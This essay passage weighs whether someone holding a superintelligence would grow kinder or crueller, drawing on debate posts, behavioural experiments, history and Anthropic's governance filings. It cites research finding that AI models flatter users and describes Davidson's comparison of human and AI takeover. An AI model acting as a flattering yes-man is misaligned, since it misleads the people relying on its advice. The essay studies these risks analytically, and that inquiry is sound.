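cousin_it also argues from what happened when Britain lost control of India. Famines had killed many millions under British rule, and he says they stopped as soon as India became independent. India has had serious food shortages since, but nothing like the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen's explanation is that a government which faces elections and a free press can't afford to let voters starve. If Sen is right, this is good evidence for accountability, which the holder would lack. It says less about how an unaccountable ruler would behave if food were free.

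### Would the holder want an honest adviser?

Much of Herd's case depends on the adviser, but cousin_it thinks the holder would never accept an honest one. He says rulers have always wanted yes-men and now want a "yes-man AI". His evidence is that the American government demanded that the AI company Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its models. That shows a government refusing limits on what it may do, but such a government could still want accurate information, including bad news.

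Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that eleven AI models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that either took their side or didn't.

On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering version mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain its effect.

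These people had nothing at stake except their opinion of themselves. But each of them saw only one version, so Cheng and colleagues didn't show that people would choose flattery over honesty if they knew which was which. Herd's reply depends on whether people know they are being flattered. He agrees that current models flatter people, but thinks a superintelligence would have to know when it was doing so. The holder of power would then have to ask for flattery, and would remember having asked. Herd thinks a person strong enough to seize power would see asking for it as weakness.

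I find this unconvincing, because people rarely ask for flattery explicitly. The holder might tell the AI to be more constructive, or to stop bringing up the valley at breakfast. Each request would seem reasonable, but after a hundred of them the AI might become a yes-man. Herd partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that people avoid those who raise painful questions and would also tell their AI to be sycophantic.

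Human friends might not correct him either. *The value of moral diversity* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a person who seized power alone could end up among people who depended on him completely and wouldn't argue with him about values. Several people with different views who shared power could challenge one another, as long as they met. Moving from one holder of power to tens or hundreds would bring most of that benefit.

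### Would time improve the holder?

Several readers of the debate doubted that security would lead to moral growth. One argued that comfort makes people complacent. In his experience, moral improvement takes hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people usually go through because something forces them to. Nothing would force someone with absolute power to do the same. People who are unhappy with their lives often try entertainment first and turn to self-improvement only when that stops working, and a superintelligence could supply entertainment that never did.

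The same reader imagined giving the machine to a three-year-old who got everything he asked for and never faced a difficulty he hadn't requested. The child might not grow into a good adult, or into an adult at all. An adult owner would start with more sense and would remember being told no. But he too could avoid learning anything he didn't want to learn.

Herd thinks a holder with unlimited time will probably change his mind for the better at some point. The reader took this to mean that each day there is a small chance the holder will ask for the right thing. Suppose he has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of asking his AI how to become a better person and taking the advice. If nothing else can happen, he has about an even chance of doing so within 19 years, and he will almost certainly do so eventually.

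But he might first ask for something he can't take back, such as feeling permanently pleased with himself. If the daily chance of that is 3 in 10,000, the chance that he ever makes the good request falls to one in four, however long he lives. More time helps only if his mistakes can be undone, and someone with this much power could easily make permanent ones.

Herd had written that a ruler was unlikely to choose a dull, unimaginative future and never change his mind. The same reader compared this to a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would choose a life without God and never try worshipping him. He also doubted Herd's guess, which he thought far too specific, that most people, after enough reflection, would let others live freely and happily while keeping plenty for their own projects. Another of Herd's critics pointed out that over the centuries a ruler might get used to treating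 people like dolls, so his sympathies could shrink as well as grow.

Herd changed the argument when he responded to the complacency objection. He said he didn't need anyone's values to improve, because most people's present values would lead them to do good things if they had enough power. In this case, power exposes a kindness the holder already has but lacked the means to act on. This argument doesn't support the claim that power purifies, but it needs far fewer assumptions than that claim does.

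### How far a little kindness would go

A simple model shows why abundance might matter so much. Let *R* be everything the holder has and *g* the amount he gives away. Let *w* be the weight he puts on what other people receive, compared with what he keeps. He chooses *g* to make this as large as possible:

ln(*R* − *g*) + *w* ln(*g*)

The natural logarithm, ln, grows more and more slowly, so a second house adds as much to his satisfaction as going from a million houses to two million. He should go on giving until the last unit is worth the same to him whether he keeps it or gives it away, which happens when 1/(*R* − *g*) = *w*/*g*. Solving for *g* gives:

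*g* = *wR* / (1 + *w*)

If *w* is 0.01, he gives away just under 1%. That is stingy by ordinary standards, but if *R* is a million times what the whole world now produces, everyone else together receives about 9,900 times present world output. Even if *w* is 0.0001, they receive about 100 times present output.

Real fortunes show the effect of scale. ThinkAdvisor's *10 Most Generous American Billionaires* (2024) reports that the 400 richest Americans had $5.4 trillion between them. If they gave 1% of that to the world's eight billion people, each person would get less than $7. If their fortunes doubled sixteen times, the same 1% would come to about $440,000 each.

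Fortune (2025) reports that billionaires donated or pledged about 3.25% of their wealth over a decade, which implies a *w* of about 0.034. According to ThinkAdvisor, a third of the 400 had given away less than 1% of their fortunes, while ten had given 20% or more, which implies a *w* of at least 0.25. So a *w* of 0.01 isn't wildly optimistic. But these donations include gifts to the donors' old universities and their own foundations, and donors often get a tax deduction and a building named after them, so the weight they give to strangers alone could be much lower.

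The model has a flaw that favours Herd. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so anybody who cares even slightly about others would find it infinitely bad to give them nothing. Real people who care slightly about strangers give them nothing all the time. A better version recognises that other people already have something of their own, *c*, and replaces ln(*g*) with ln(*c* + *g*). The holder then gives

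*g* = (*wR* − *c*) / (1 + *w*)

or nothing, if that comes out below zero. If *c* is present world output and *w* is 0.01, he gives nothing at all until he has a hundred times world output. At a million times, he gives 9,900 times world output, almost exactly as before.

This version partly helps Herd, because a businessman who has never given to charity might still become very generous with the machine. It also makes him hard to judge beforehand. A man whose *w* is 0.001 and a man whose *w* is zero would both give nothing with ordinary wealth, but with the machine the first would make everybody rich and the second would still give nothing.

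### Where the model breaks down

If *w* is zero, other people get only what they can make for themselves, and only if the holder doesn't want the land they use. It's hard to say how many people have a *w* of zero. In the dictator game, a person divides some money with a stranger who can't object. Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred studies of the game in 2011 and found that people gave away about 28% of the money on average, but about 36% of them gave nothing.

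Some of that generosity seems to depend on which choices players have. John List reported in 2007 that 71% of players gave something in an ordinary version of the game. When he also let players take up to five dollars from the stranger, only about 10% gave anything. The holder could take whatever he liked from anyone, but he would have much less reason than these players to want the money.

If *w* is negative, the holder wants other people to have as little as possible, and the machine makes that easy too. Herd accepts this, and it accounts for much of his 1 to 10% estimate. He thinks fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others. He expects a good result on average as long as the holder's goodwill outweighs his ill will.

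But goodwill towards one group doesn't cancel out hatred of another. Suppose the holder puts a weight of 0.01 on helping most people and 0.001 on making his enemies suffer, so that he wishes people ten times more good than harm. If both follow the first formula, he spends about 9,900 times present world output on helping people and about 990 times on making his enemies suffer. Most people would live in luxury, and Herd might count that as a good future despite the enemies' suffering.

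A survey of more than a thousand people suggests such feelings are not very rare. Respondents said whether they would create a system that made those who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. About 10 to 14% of the Americans and 16 to 19% of the Chinese respondents consistently endorsed statements of this kind. Some of them may have been joking, though people who clicked at random would hardly ever have been counted. Agreeing to eternal torment on a questionnaire is also much easier than ordering it. Still, many of these people are probably kind to their neighbours, a combination that Herd's average would hide.

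A desire for status can also reverse the result. A holder who enjoys being far ahead of other people loses something when they catch up. If he puts a weight of 0.01 on their welfare and 0.02 on staying ahead, the net weight is −0.01, and he gives nothing. A reader of the debate pointed out that people in rich countries are already fairly safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd replied that the easiest way for the holder to be liked would be to give people what they want. That may be less true if he wants to be feared or to be first rather than to be loved.

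The machine would give its owner power immediately but couldn't make anyone respect him, and an owner who feels that nobody respects him could behave worse. In 2012 Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky reported an experiment in which people chose tasks for a partner. Those who had power over the partner but had been told that others looked down on their role chose more humiliating tasks, such as barking like a dog.

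Rivals would make generosity dangerous. cousin_it expects that if several people had such power, those who spent least on ordinary people would win. Suppose two holders both double their resources every month, but one gives away 1% of his each month before doubling the rest. After 69 months he has half as much as his rival. Herd thinks such a contest would end fairly soon, and that even a small share of such fast-growing wealth would make everybody rich. cousin_it replies that competition can use up any amount of wealth, and that a holder who refuses to compete gets taken over. A sole holder wouldn't have this problem, unless he feared somebody was building a second machine.

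The formula also leaves out control. It counts how much people receive, but not who decides what they receive or what they must do to get it. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, governments in Canada, the United States and Australia took Indigenous children from their families and put them in institutions, and many of the officials involved believed they were helping. The holder could give everyone 9,900 times as much as they have now and still decide where they lived and what their children learned. Herd thinks a basically good person would leave people free to think and speak because controlling their thoughts is obviously evil, but some people who have tried to control others' thoughts didn't see it as evil.

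A comfortable life for everyone is also a much lower standard than the best possible future, which Herd thinks is a real possibility under a single ruler. *The value of moral diversity* is more pessimistic about that. It assumes that only a few people would find out what is truly best and devote most of their resources to it. If one person in 10,000 would do so, a single holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being such a person, while a group of 10,000 holders has a 63% chance of including at least one. But having more holders also increases the risk that one of them will destroy everything. If all that matters is reaching the best possible future, the paper's rough estimate of the best number of holders is between 10,000 and a million.

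### Davidson on people who seize the world

The model takes *w* as given, but some people are more likely than others to gain this much power. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself. He leans towards thinking the person would be worse. One reason is that a person willing to seize the world is probably less moral than someone picked at random, and more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Another is that people sometimes want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

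This is the selection argument again, and the earlier formula gives its effect on Herd's figures. If 1% of people are sadistic towards most others and they are ten times as likely as everyone else to seize the world, about 9% of those who seize it would be sadists, which is near the top of Herd's range for very bad outcomes. If they are fifty times as likely, the figure is 34%. So Herd's estimate holds only if cruel people have a fairly modest advantage in seizing power, and nobody has measured that advantage. The argument applies to the head of state, who sent his security service to take the machine, but not to a businessman who found it in a basement.

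Davidson himself gives the main reply, which is that many bad people behave badly to get something. A person who already rules the world and has everything would have less reason to behave badly, so he might act more morally once his power was secure.

A reader of Herd's essay called the same idea wishful thinking. He said a decent person wouldn't hurt others even when tempted, while an ordinary evil person will do great harm for a small profit or a little pleasure. On this view, a man who tortured people only for money was still evil, and his having a motive isn't very reassuring. Herd answered that most powerful people have some empathy, and that profit would no longer be a motive.

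The argument that such power would corrupt more and the argument that it would corrupt less seem to be about different harms. A man who cares a hundredth as much about a stranger as about himself will do a stranger almost a hundred units of harm to gain one for himself. If the gain is money, the machine removes the temptation, and he may live harmlessly for centuries. But if he wants amusement, or the pleasure of winning an argument, the machine makes the temptation easier to satisfy.

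Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong also argued about whether such a ruler would keep humanity alive. One thought he would, because once people have enough to eat, most of what they want, whether love or everyone cowering in fear, has to come from other people. Another expected AI companions to be funnier, braver and more attractive than any human, so a ruler who didn't care about people could replace them. This is close to cousin_it's worry about new creatures. The first reader still thought a terrible human ruler was far better than extinction, because survivors might one day have a better life.

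A third reader suggested that cruel rulers care mostly about what happens near them, so people in distant galaxies might be left in peace. Someone objected that most people have strong opinions about how everyone should live, however far away. Each description fits some rulers, since a sadist who wants to watch his victims may harm only people nearby, while a ruler with a doctrine threatens everyone he can reach.

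The philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the danger of letting a few people control an AI that could dominate humanity, and concludes that "Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power." Assuming this may be wisest for anyone deciding whether to create such power. But it could be true even if Herd were right about most people, because a 5% chance of permanent tyranny is reason enough not to trust anyone.

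### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test several of these premises without giving anybody absolute power. To find out whether people want honest advice, they could let participants choose between a flattering adviser and an honest one, tell them which is which, and see whether participants switch after a month of unwelcome answers. If most people kept the honest adviser, cousin_it's prediction would look much weaker.

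The second version of the model of cheap generosity predicts that people will give away a larger share as they get richer. In the lottery experiment, with prizes of up to 1,000 euros, people promised a smaller share as the prize grew, which counts against the model over that range. A better test would follow the same people as their fortunes grew from a million dollars to a billion, though even a billionaire has far less than the machine's owner would.

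History can help test how fear affects rulers. If Herd is right, rulers should become milder after a serious threat to them has passed, and the safest rulers should be the mildest. Researchers could check this for the same ruler at different times, as Jones and Olken did for economic growth. It would be harder to find rulers who were safe because they were strong rather than popular. This distinction matters because popular rulers may have been kinder in the first place.

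No existing evidence can test what centuries of security would do to a person. Louis XIV of France reigned for 72 years, and as he was dying in 1715 he is said to have told his five-year-old heir that he had loved war too much. That may be the kind of growth Herd has in mind, but it came after half a century of wars, and Louis had rivals, debts and courtiers the whole time. Jones and Olken found no sign that leaders' economic records got worse or better the longer they ruled. The holder would be the first person to have power with nothing to fear, and any effect on their character would affect everyone else.

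## Can a holder guard against becoming corrupt?

Nobody knows what decades of secure power would do to a person, so a sensible holder would take precautions before any change could begin. The holder could give up the machine, make rules that can't be broken later, answer to other people, or share control with them. Each has worked for somebody with ordinary power, but usually because other people were strong enough to help.

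### Washington's refusals

George Washington commanded the American army in the war of independence. On 23 December 1783, with the war won, he handed his commission back to Congress and went home to his farm in Virginia. He became president in 1789. In 1796 he announced that he wouldn't stand for a third term, though the constitution then set no limit, and he left office in March 1797.

Yudkowsky, who advises people to avoid seizing power, admired Washington for refusing a crown, but that refusal is mostly legend. In May 1782 Lewis Nicola, a colonel in Washington's army, sent him a long letter about unpaid wages and the weakness of republics, and suggested that he might lead a new state, perhaps with the title of king. Washington replied the same day that nothing in the war had pained him more. Nicola had no authority to make him king, and Congress never offered him the title.

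George Washington sacrificed less than it seems when he resigned his command in December 1783 and declined to seek a third term as president in 1796. When he resigned, most of the army had gone home, and ruling thirteen states by force would have meant another war. In 1796 he was 64, tired, and sick of what the newspapers were printing about him. The machine's owner would have much more to give up and could keep it without any effort.

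A man can give up power over a country and still hold on tightly to power over a household, as Washington did. He held more than a hundred people in slavery, and few outsiders could interfere with how he treated them. Pennsylvania law let enslaved people claim their freedom once their owner had kept them in the state for six months, so while he lived in Philadelphia as president, he had the people he enslaved there sent out of the state before the time was up. Ona Judge escaped from his household in 1796, the year of his farewell address, and he tried more than once to get her back. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

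The usual objection to refusing the technology is that somebody worse will get it. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) argued that abandoning research wouldn't work, because China, Europe and Japan all had thriving programmes and related fields were making the work easier. He also thought the benefits, such as cheap manufacturing and better medicine, were too great to give up. Nobody has built a nanofactory in the 24 years since, so a refusal might delay the technology for longer than he expected.

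Suppose the scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that she would abuse the machine. If she destroys it and somebody else builds another, the new owner will probably have fought for it, and on the invented figures used earlier, such a person has a 36% chance of being an abuser. Destroying the machine then makes abuse less likely only if the chance that nobody will build another is above 72%. But the 10% is her own estimate. If she is really no better than the people who fight for power, destroying the machine lowers the risk even if there is only a small chance that nobody will build another.

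### Why a promise to oneself doesn't bind

A promise to use the machine only in certain ways would not bind a holder who keeps it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the same point about rulers in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." A ruler who makes the laws can repeal any law that gets in his way, so he was never really subject to it.

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The plan works because the crew have wax in their ears and can't hear the song, and Odysseus can't untie himself. The holder could give his machines the same kind of order, but he could then build other machines to free him.

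Kings have accepted limits when they wanted something in return. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying his bankers, who couldn't make him pay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament had enough control over taxes to hold the crown to its debts, and people became much more willing to lend. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast reported in 1989 that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. William III put up with Parliament partly because he needed the money to fight France. The machine's owner would never need a loan, so he wouldn't have that reason to accept limits.

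If the holder owned a superintelligence, he might be able to use it to restrain himself. He could order it never to help anyone silence critics, and to refuse him if he later changed his mind. This could work if nothing else he owned was strong enough to defeat the AI. But he would be writing a permanent rule when he was new to power, and any mistake in it would be permanent too. He could allow exceptions for emergencies, but then someone would have to decide what counted as an emergency, and if he decided, the rule wouldn't restrain him.

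Seth Herd, who expects secure power to improve people, doubts that a holder would guard against becoming corrupt, because doing so means giving up freedom. He seems to be right about most people. But this is also a problem for his argument, because a holder who won't give up freedom can't protect himself against the possibility that Herd is wrong.

### How Anthropic's founders limited themselves

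Company founders face a smaller version of the problem. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is meant to help it balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later a majority. The trust has now elected a majority, as planned.

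When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it divided control as follows, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Who votes | What they decide |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors, and has no other general vote |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
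| Employees, through their own class of shares | Certain limited matters |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |

According to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. It therefore influences the company mainly through the directors it chooses.

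The founders' control has some limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes follow those of the public. Their share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This still limits the founders, because they have to persuade people who can refuse, though those people work for a company the founders run. Outsiders have had trouble checking the details. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and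 inferred that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which isn't public.

The founders have been more willing to give up money than votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the pledges at $112 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that the filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Even a founder who gave away 98% of their shares would keep a say over the controlling vote. There are decent reasons to keep that control, since outside investors might push the company to take more risks for profit. Buffett's plan likewise gave his fortune away but left his children in control of it.

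All of these arrangements depend on courts to enforce them. If the managers of Anthropic, a Delaware company, locked out a director whom the trust had elected, a judge could order them to stop. The machine's owner could copy every clause of the charter, but no judge could make him obey it.

### Having to answer to people

A holder who can't bind himself might still behave better if he had to explain himself to others. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson tested something close to this in an experiment published in 2008. One person divided some money with an anonymous stranger, who had to accept whatever was offered. When the stranger could send the divider a written message afterwards, the share of dividers who gave nothing fell from about 40% to about 20%, and the share who divided the money equally rose from about 30% to about 50%.

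The message couldn't cost the dividers any money, so many people seem to care what a stranger thinks of them even when the stranger is powerless. Diana Rus, Daan van Knippenberg and Barbara Wisse reported in 2012 that powerful leaders were also less self-serving when they had to account for their decisions. This is encouraging because people could still criticise the machine's owner even if they could do nothing else to him.

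But the dividers couldn't refuse the message. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let people choose between dividing $10 with a stranger and leaving with $9 without the stranger ever learning about the money. About a third left. They could have kept all $10 if they had been willing to look selfish, so they gave up a dollar to avoid answering to anyone. The holder could avoid complaints without giving up anything, by not reading them or by surrounding himself with flattering advisers.

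The economist Benjamin Olken tested accountability on people with real authority. He studied 608 Indonesian villages where local officials were building roads with public money, and had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Officials normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. When Olken arranged for some of them to be told that an audit was certain, the share of road spending that went missing fell from about 28% to about 19%.

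In other villages, he sent out hundreds of invitations to meetings where officials had to explain how they had spent the money. More villagers came, but on average this hardly changed how much went missing. Ellingsen and Johannesson's result may therefore hold for small sums among strangers but not for an official who has lived with his neighbours' opinion of him for years. The auditors could also start a prosecution, which most villagers couldn't do. Even with audits, some of the corruption only changed form, since officials who expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives.

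David Brin, an American science-fiction writer, proposed a much broader kind of accountability in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He argued that cameras and sensors would spread no matter what anyone did about it, and that if only the powerful could use them, everyone else would be at their mercy. He therefore wanted ordinary people to be able to watch the police and the rich in return, which he calls reciprocal accountability. The holder could adopt it by letting anyone see what his machines were making and what orders he had given them.

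Phoenix thought openness might be part of the answer, and noted that democracies, which are fairly open, rarely have famines or fight one another. But he said openness needs people to build and maintain the means of communication, a public that keeps paying attention, and investigators who can trace harm back to whoever caused it. The owner of the machine could interfere with all three. He would own the network, he could distract people with endless entertainment, and he could do harm with devices too small to see.

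The holder could also ignore critics because, as Phoenix feared, he wouldn't need their labour. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, made a related objection to Brin in 2008. He argued that if a policeman demands your papers, seeing his doesn't help much, because he can arrest you and you can't arrest him.

Criticism could still affect a holder who wanted friendship or honest praise, but only for as long as he went on wanting them.

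### Dividing the machine between several bodies

If watching the holder isn't enough, other people may need to share control. In *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications*, Phoenix (2002) based a plan for this on the work of Jane Jacobs, a writer on cities and economics. Jacobs thought that soldiers and police follow a guardian code, which values loyalty, allows force and deception, and forbids trade. Businesses follow a commercial code, which forbids force and requires honesty and respect for contracts. Phoenix added an information code for people such as volunteer programmers, who publish everything they make and give it away because copying costs them nothing.

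Jacobs thought that an organisation that mixes these codes becomes a "monstrous moral hybrid". Her examples include a police department that paid its officers like salesmen, with bonuses for arrests, and got many false arrests.

In his second paper, Phoenix applied this to nanofactories. A guardian body would stop people from making weapons and dangerous drugs. Businesses would develop and sell products, and volunteers would design free goods for people who couldn't pay. Almost everyone would have access to a factory with the necessary limits built in, because otherwise people would get unrestricted ones on the black market. The bodies would keep one another in check.

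A sole holder would be a complete hybrid, since he would police the machine's products, set their prices and own all the designs. He could divide these jobs among separate bodies. But the guardian body would have the weapons, and Phoenix recognized that one body might take over the others' work. He expected that such a body would eventually govern badly and fall, as the Soviet Union did after trying to run commerce by command. He thought nanotechnology would move too fast for anyone to wait for that, though. He later admitted that plans to divide power this way need something outside them to enforce their limits.

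He had also suggested a government of people who agreed to have some of their impulses weakened biochemically. But lowering their testosterone, for example, might not be enough, since extra power made even the low-testosterone leaders in Bendahan's game more selfish. Chinese emperors tried a crude version of this when they employed eunuchs, who couldn't found dynasties of their own. Yet in the 1620s the eunuch Wei Zhongxian came to dominate the court, had his critics tortured to death, and let officials build temples to him while he was still alive. A governor who controlled the machine could also make a drug to reverse the treatment.

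### Would a small group be safer than one person?

Herd prefers a small cooperative group to a single ruler. If a superintelligence carried out roughly the average of what the group's members wanted, and none of them could gain by fighting the others, one sadist in the group would have little influence.

Suppose that five people control the machine by majority vote, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being an abuser. The chance of an abusive majority is less than 1%. If they competed for power to get their places, and each has the 36% chance used earlier, the chance of an abusive majority rises to 25%. If 80% of people would misuse the machine, it is 94%, compared with 80% for one person chosen by lot. So group control lowers the risk of abuse if most people would use the machine well, but raises it if most would not.

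These figures also assume that the members vote independently, but people who share power make deals. In 43 BC Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus took joint control of Rome and drew up a list of people to kill. According to Plutarch, Octavian tried for two days to save the orator Cicero, then gave him up in exchange for Antony giving up his own uncle and Lepidus his brother. Cicero was killed, but the other two escaped. If the three rulers had averaged their wishes instead of trading, some of the victims might have been safe, because one ruler wanted them dead and another wanted them alive. The three later fought each other, and by 30 BC only Octavian was still in power.

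Herd's condition that nobody can gain by fighting would prevent the war but not the trading. The members could agree to a rule against trades, but they would be enforcing it themselves.

A holder could make sharing harder to undo by building a machine that runs only when three out of five people turn their keys. American nuclear missile crews work under a similar rule, so that no officer can launch a missile alone. But unlike a missile, this machine could make another machine, so any three keyholders who agreed could use it once to print a second one without a lock. The other two might never find out unless they inspected everything the machine made, which would be easier for a group of five than for eight billion people.

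### Which precautions would suit which holder

Only the businessman could give the machine up for good by destroying it. He found it in a basement and doesn't know how it works, so he couldn't rebuild it if he changed his mind. He may find destroying it hard, since his career has taught him to see such a machine as an opportunity. Answering to people would come more naturally because he is used to customers' complaints, and he might behave like the people who gave more when they expected a message. For this to help much, he would have to arrange to hear from people who didn't depend on him, before he got used to hearing only thanks.

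Giving the machine up would be easiest for the scientist, because she never wanted power. But she would still know how to build another, so anyone who wanted one would have a reason to kidnap her. Sharing control with other experts probably suits her better, since they could understand what the machine was making. They would need their own keys to the machine, because she might easily overrule them if they could only give advice. Her training would also tempt her to share the design with everyone, as the information code recommends, but that could let any murderer make weapons.

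Rulers as bad as the head of state have given up power, though it is harder to imagine him doing so. Lucius Cornelius Sulla made himself dictator of Rome in 82 BC and had many hundreds of his enemies killed, perhaps thousands. A few years later he resigned and, according to the historian Appian, walked around the city without a bodyguard. He could do this safely because he had settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans across Italy. The head of state might also retire if he felt safe enough, and other countries could help by promising not to prosecute him, though many of his victims would find that hard to accept.

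Promises and criticism would do little to restrain a holder who broke the law when it still applied to him and jailed the people who complained. Other people would have to impose limits on him before the machine was working. In those days or weeks, he would still need engineers to run it and security officers to guard it. In return for their help, they could demand keys that the machine would need to operate. They might be no kinder than he is, but he would need their agreement to use it.
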